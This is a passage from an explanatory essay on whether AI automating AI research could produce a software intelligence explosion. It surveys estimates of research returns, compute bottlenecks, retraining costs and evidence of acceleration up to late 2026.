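Nobody can measure r directly for AI researchers, because no AI yet does all the research. But r can be estimated from human research by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of cumulative research effort. Image-recognition software doubled in efficiency about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. If cumulative research effort doubled about every twelve and a half months, r was 1.4, which is Epoch AI's central estimate. The plausible range is 0.8 to 2.4.

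Epoch AI's central estimates of r for other kinds of software are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method of allocating limited resources), 1.6 for reducing the data an AI needs to learn by trial and error, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most are above 1, but they come from periods when researchers also had more computing power every year. Eth and Davidson think r for AI software as a whole is about 1 to 4 under those conditions, and about 0.5 to 2 if compute stops growing.

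Davidson and Houlden narrow this to a median of 1.2. They start from image recognition and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None (image recognition) | 1.4 | Efficiency doubled 1.4 times when the number of researchers doubled |
| Greater ability | 2.8 | Cheaper training also allows more capable AI |
| Improvements after the main training run | 4 | Scaffolding, better prompts and further training add to the gains |
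| No growth in compute for experiments | 3 | Extra thinking helps less without extra experiments |
| No growth in the scale of hardware | 1.7 | Each new scale used to offer a fresh set of easy improvements |
| Progress before full automation | 1.2 | The easiest improvements will already be gone |

Differences between people enter the calculation through the adjustment for ability. Davidson and Houlden ask how many doublings of the number of copies would be as useful as one doubling of training efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden use 2.

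Their conclusion depends heavily on this choice. If we use 1.7 and keep the other adjustments the same, r is about 1.0 and progress doesn't accelerate. With 2.5, r is about 1.5. If doubling the efficiency of training were worth only one doubling of copies, r would be about 0.6 and progress would slow from the start. So the case for acceleration depends partly on whether more able researchers are worth much more than additional ones, as Einstein's example suggests they are.

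### Simulating an explosion

Davidson and Houlden then simulate what happens after AI takes over all AI research. They assume that the company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AIs that think 30 times as fast. Software had been doubling every three months, by their estimate. The new workforce makes it improve between 2 and 32 times as fast, with a median of 8, so at the median the first doubling takes about 11 days. The simulation then repeats four steps:

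1. Double the software.
2. Add the time this took to the total.
3. Calculate how long the next doubling will take.
4. Reduce r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero when software reaches its limit.

The rule in the third step is

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).

The new number, p, accounts for researchers getting in one another's way and having to share chips. At its median of 0.3, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only about 23 percent faster. Any acceleration is therefore much gentler than in the example with papers. If r is 1.2, each doubling takes only about 3 percent less time than the last.

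Davidson and Houlden ran the simulation many times, drawing r from a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and the distance to the limit from their range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. In about 60 percent of runs, AI made more than three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, in a single year. In about 20 percent, it made more than ten. Three years is roughly the time between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. Because they attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute, three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

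They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. One source of error is that less capable AI will probably find many of the easy improvements before full automation. In a version where AI takes over research gradually, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rises from about 20 to about 30 percent, but part of the increase comes from starting with a higher r and a more distant limit.

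The distance to the limit matters because it determines how quickly r falls. If r starts at 1.2 and falls steadily to zero at the limit, it reaches 1 after a sixth of the distance. We can apply their rule to two cases, using the median values for everything else. In the first, the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the middle of their range. In the second, it is 4 orders of magnitude away, which is their central estimate of the gap between the first AI able to do all of AI research and human learning.

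| | Limit 11 orders of magnitude away | Limit 4 orders of magnitude away |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings before the limit | 37 | 13 |
| Doublings before acceleration ends | 6 | 2 |
| First doubling | 11.4 days | 11.4 days |
| Fastest doubling | 10.0 days | 10.8 days |
| Doublings in the first year | 23 | 13 |
| Equivalent years of recent AI progress | 2.9 | 1.6 |

If human learning is close to the best possible, as Cannell believes, acceleration ends almost at once. Software still improves about 8,000-fold within the year, which is an enormous change but not an explosion.

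Even with the more distant limit, progress hardly accelerates. The doubling time falls by only 12 percent before it rises again. If progress had continued at eight times its old rate, there would have been 32 doublings in the first year, more than the 23 in the table. Most of the progress in this example comes from the initial jump in speed, when AI replaces human researchers. The 60 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence for the fifth premise than it seems, because three years of progress can happen in one year without any compounding.

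Compounding matters much more when r is high. If r starts at 3.6 and the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress accelerates for about 26 doublings, and by the end each doubling takes less than a day. Davidson and Houlden say that making ten years of progress in one year would probably require both a distant limit and an r that stays high until software is close to that limit.

They have little evidence that r falls steadily. If r stayed at 1.2 until software had almost reached a limit 11 orders of magnitude away, software would end up improving about three and a half times as fast as at the start of the simulation. But r could also fall much sooner, for example if most of the remaining improvements required experiments too large for the company's chips.

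### Whether more thinking can replace more compute

The main objection to the fifth premise is that fixed compute limits how many experiments a company can run. Choosing better experiments helps only until researchers are using the chips as well as anyone could. If ideas then keep getting harder to find, each improvement needs more experiments than the last, and progress slows.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. If companies use 2 percent more compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, the elasticity is 2. When the elasticity is above 1, enough labour can make up for a shortage of compute, but when it is below 1, the shortage limits output however much labour is added.

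A note by Tom Davidson, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), works out how high the ceiling would be. If labour and compute are equally important at the start, the standard economic formula gives

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)),

where σ is the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with compute fixed |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times |
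| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |
| 1 or more | no maximum |

Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, software could never improve more than five or six times as fast as it does now, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how clever they were.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity for AI research itself. They collected data on wages, staff and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee. This looks like substitution of compute for labor, and the paper's first estimate of the elasticity is 2.58.

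Their second estimate replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the companies' largest training runs. The largest runs grew faster than compute became cheaper, so the price of each experiment rose faster than wages. Yet the companies kept spending a larger share of their money on compute, which suggests that they couldn't replace the experiments with more staff. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The true elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is close enough to zero to be consistent with no substitution. In that case, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more large experiments.

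So the same data support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Both estimates are also fragile. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They assumed, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This implies that the number of large experiments never changed, which makes the second estimate especially doubtful. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. An elasticity of 0.89 would allow a speed-up of about 300 times. It is below 1, but the difference is within the margin of error.

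Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling than in manufacturing:

- Better algorithms make experiments cheaper, so a company can run more of them on the same chips.
- Economists measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster.
- Their data usually cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of workers to equipment, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude.
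- Elasticities tend to be higher in the long run, once companies have reorganised their work, and fast-thinking AIs might reorganise theirs in days or weeks.
- Researchers need only one good way around the shortage, such as better scaffolding or smaller experiments.

A sceptic could answer the first point that only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, and that more efficient algorithms don't increase their number because companies use the compute they save to make their largest models better. Davidson replies that the number of experiments of that size the world can run has fallen over the past ten years, yet software progress hasn't slowed. This is a good reply, but companies' total compute grew enormously in that time, so the past ten years don't show what would happen if compute stopped growing. Small experiments can also mislead. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's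 GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

A reader of Davidson's note raised another problem for the economic formula. Compute for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while labour has grown by only three or four. If neither could replace the other, extra compute should have become almost worthless, yet companies still want more of it. Davidson found this argument convincing against the simplest version of the objection, but less convincing against the version that counts only large experiments, because their number has not grown in the same way.

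He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, a shortage of compute makes little difference until AI supplies about 100,000 times as much research labour as people do. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that software improves by at least five orders of magnitude in a year without extra hardware. A later Epoch AI essay, whose author expects strong compute bottlenecks, gives about 15 percent for much the same outcome, so the two disagree less than the tone of the debate suggests.

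Epoch AI has also shown that r can fall below 1 even without a hard ceiling. It estimated that about two-thirds of a leading company's research spending goes on compute and one-third on staff. If the elasticity is exactly 1 and these shares reflect how much each input contributes, doubling the labour alone raises total research effort by a factor of

2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26.

It then takes three doublings of labour to match one doubling of both inputs, so r is a third as large. The estimate for image recognition falls from 1.4 to about 0.5, and all of Epoch AI's other estimates in that analysis also fall below 1. Davidson and Houlden lowered their estimate only from 4 to 3 to account for the same problem. Dividing by three at that step would have given them a final r of about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

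### Improvements that need larger training runs

All these estimates of r assume that the measured improvement in software came from research, but some of it may have come from larger training runs instead. In its essay, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has recently been falling about tenfold a year, with a plausible range of 2-fold to 50-fold. Many earlier estimates of r assumed a threefold annual fall. On its own, the faster rate would roughly double those estimates.

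*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, casts doubt on that correction. According to Epoch AI, they compared a modern Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with an LSTM, an older type that reads text one word at a time. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to perform equally well at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the trend continues, it would need more than 20,000 times less at 10²³ FLOP.

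Most of that advantage comes from two changes, the switch to Transformers and DeepMind's better balance between model size and the amount of training text. The advantage kept growing because companies kept training with more compute. A company that switched to Transformers at 10¹⁵ FLOP and never used more compute would have gained a factor of 6.3 from the switch and nothing more after that.

This weakens the claim that an explosion could happen without more compute. If a few inventions became more valuable as training runs grew, past software progress overstates what research can achieve at a fixed scale, and r is lower than it seems. Davidson and Houlden allow for something similar when they reduce r from 3 to 1.7, but the true reduction could be larger.

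The evidence has gaps, though. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the figure of 20,000 comes from extrapolating their results by five orders of magnitude. They also did not test better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most recent software progress. For example, DistilBERT, a small language model that learned from a larger one called BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's ability with 3 percent of the training compute. That 3 percent excludes the compute used to train BERT, and learning from a larger model can't by itself take an AI beyond the best existing one. But leading models improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by larger scale.

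Software can also improve a great deal on fixed hardware, at least when the model is tiny. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible on eight chips. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times as fast. METR, which studied the contest, estimated that each 1 percent gain took about 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. Some of these improvements might not help in a model 10,000 times as large.

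### The cost of retraining

Comparing Einstein's brain with an average physicist's also leaves out the time that retraining takes. Einstein could use a better way to approach a problem as soon as he thought of it. But as Cannell pointed out, a better learning algorithm usually requires a new training run. For a leading model, that can take months.

Suppose software doubles every 11 days, as it does at the start of Davidson and Houlden's median case, and a training run takes 60 days. Researchers would make five to six doublings' worth of improvements before the new model was ready to use any of them. Progress would depend as much on the length of a training run as on the researchers' speed.

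The company can use some of its improvements to shorten training runs. In Eth and Davidson's example, training becomes 30 times as efficient, and the company could use a factor of 3 to finish sooner and the remaining factor of 10 to train a better model. If it keeps doing this, the runs keep getting shorter, but each new model is a smaller advance than it could have been.

Davidson and Houlden tested how much retraining time matters by assuming that training must become twice as fast each time research does. In their typical accelerating case, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles without retraining, and six times with it. This barely changed their results. The chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at just under 60 percent, largely because much of that progress comes from the initial jump in speed.

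Retraining would matter more in the extreme cases. If software doubled every day, a company would need to train new models within hours to keep up. With compute fixed, each training run would also take chips from the company's experiments and its AI researchers. Better scaffolding, better prompts and short periods of extra training avoid this problem, but nobody knows how much they can improve the software before the company needs a new model.

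### Signs of acceleration by late 2026

AI companies now use AI for a much larger share of their research than they did a year ago. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on recursive self-improvement, cites Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80 percent of the company's code and that the amount of code per person has risen eightfold. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August, though Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day by late August, according to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026).

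These figures show how much work AI does, not how much faster AI improves as a result. A company can write eight times as much code and still have to wait for the same experiments to run. Anthropic has reported no sustained twofold acceleration in AI progress. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam found no clear upward trend in how well OpenAI's models did on real research tasks. METR had six AI models try to improve on an advanced entry from the NanoGPT speedrun, and The Decoder reports that the models made only small contributions.

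The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, shows a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Progress sped up around 2024 but has been roughly steady since then, even though AI now does much more of the research.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how strong the feedback would have to be. They consider two ways in which better software affects the search for further improvements. It changes how hard the next improvement is to find, and it makes AI more capable, which helps with the research. They measure each effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1 percent. Progress accelerates by itself if

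a + (b × c) > 1,

where a is the direct effect of better software on the rate of improvement, b is its effect on AI's capability, and c is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement. For instance, if a is 0.6 because ideas are getting harder to find, b × c must be more than 0.4. When AI does all the research, this is the same condition as r being above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. At 14 points a year, 9 percent per point would make research a little over three times as productive each year, while 15 percent would make it seven times as productive. The 9 percent estimate relies on reports of how much AI helps engineers, so it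 may be too high for research as a whole. But they also see signs that the figure is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

In a 2026 note for METR, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham call the calculation a very loose first draft. They list many possible bottlenecks, including data, experiments and compute, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

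A steady trend can't show whether software gains compound, because the feedback may strengthen before its effects become visible. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents another mathematical model, in which AI research can become self-amplifying while progress still looks ordinary. Progress in the model can also be very fast without being self-amplifying, because researchers are productive. If companies share their discoveries, the industry as a whole could become self-amplifying when no single company is.

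All of these measurements also come from a period when companies were buying far more chips every year, so if the index had risen faster in 2026, the extra compute might have been responsible. It rose at a steady rate despite more chips and much more AI labour, which suggests that software alone was not yet producing an acceleration.
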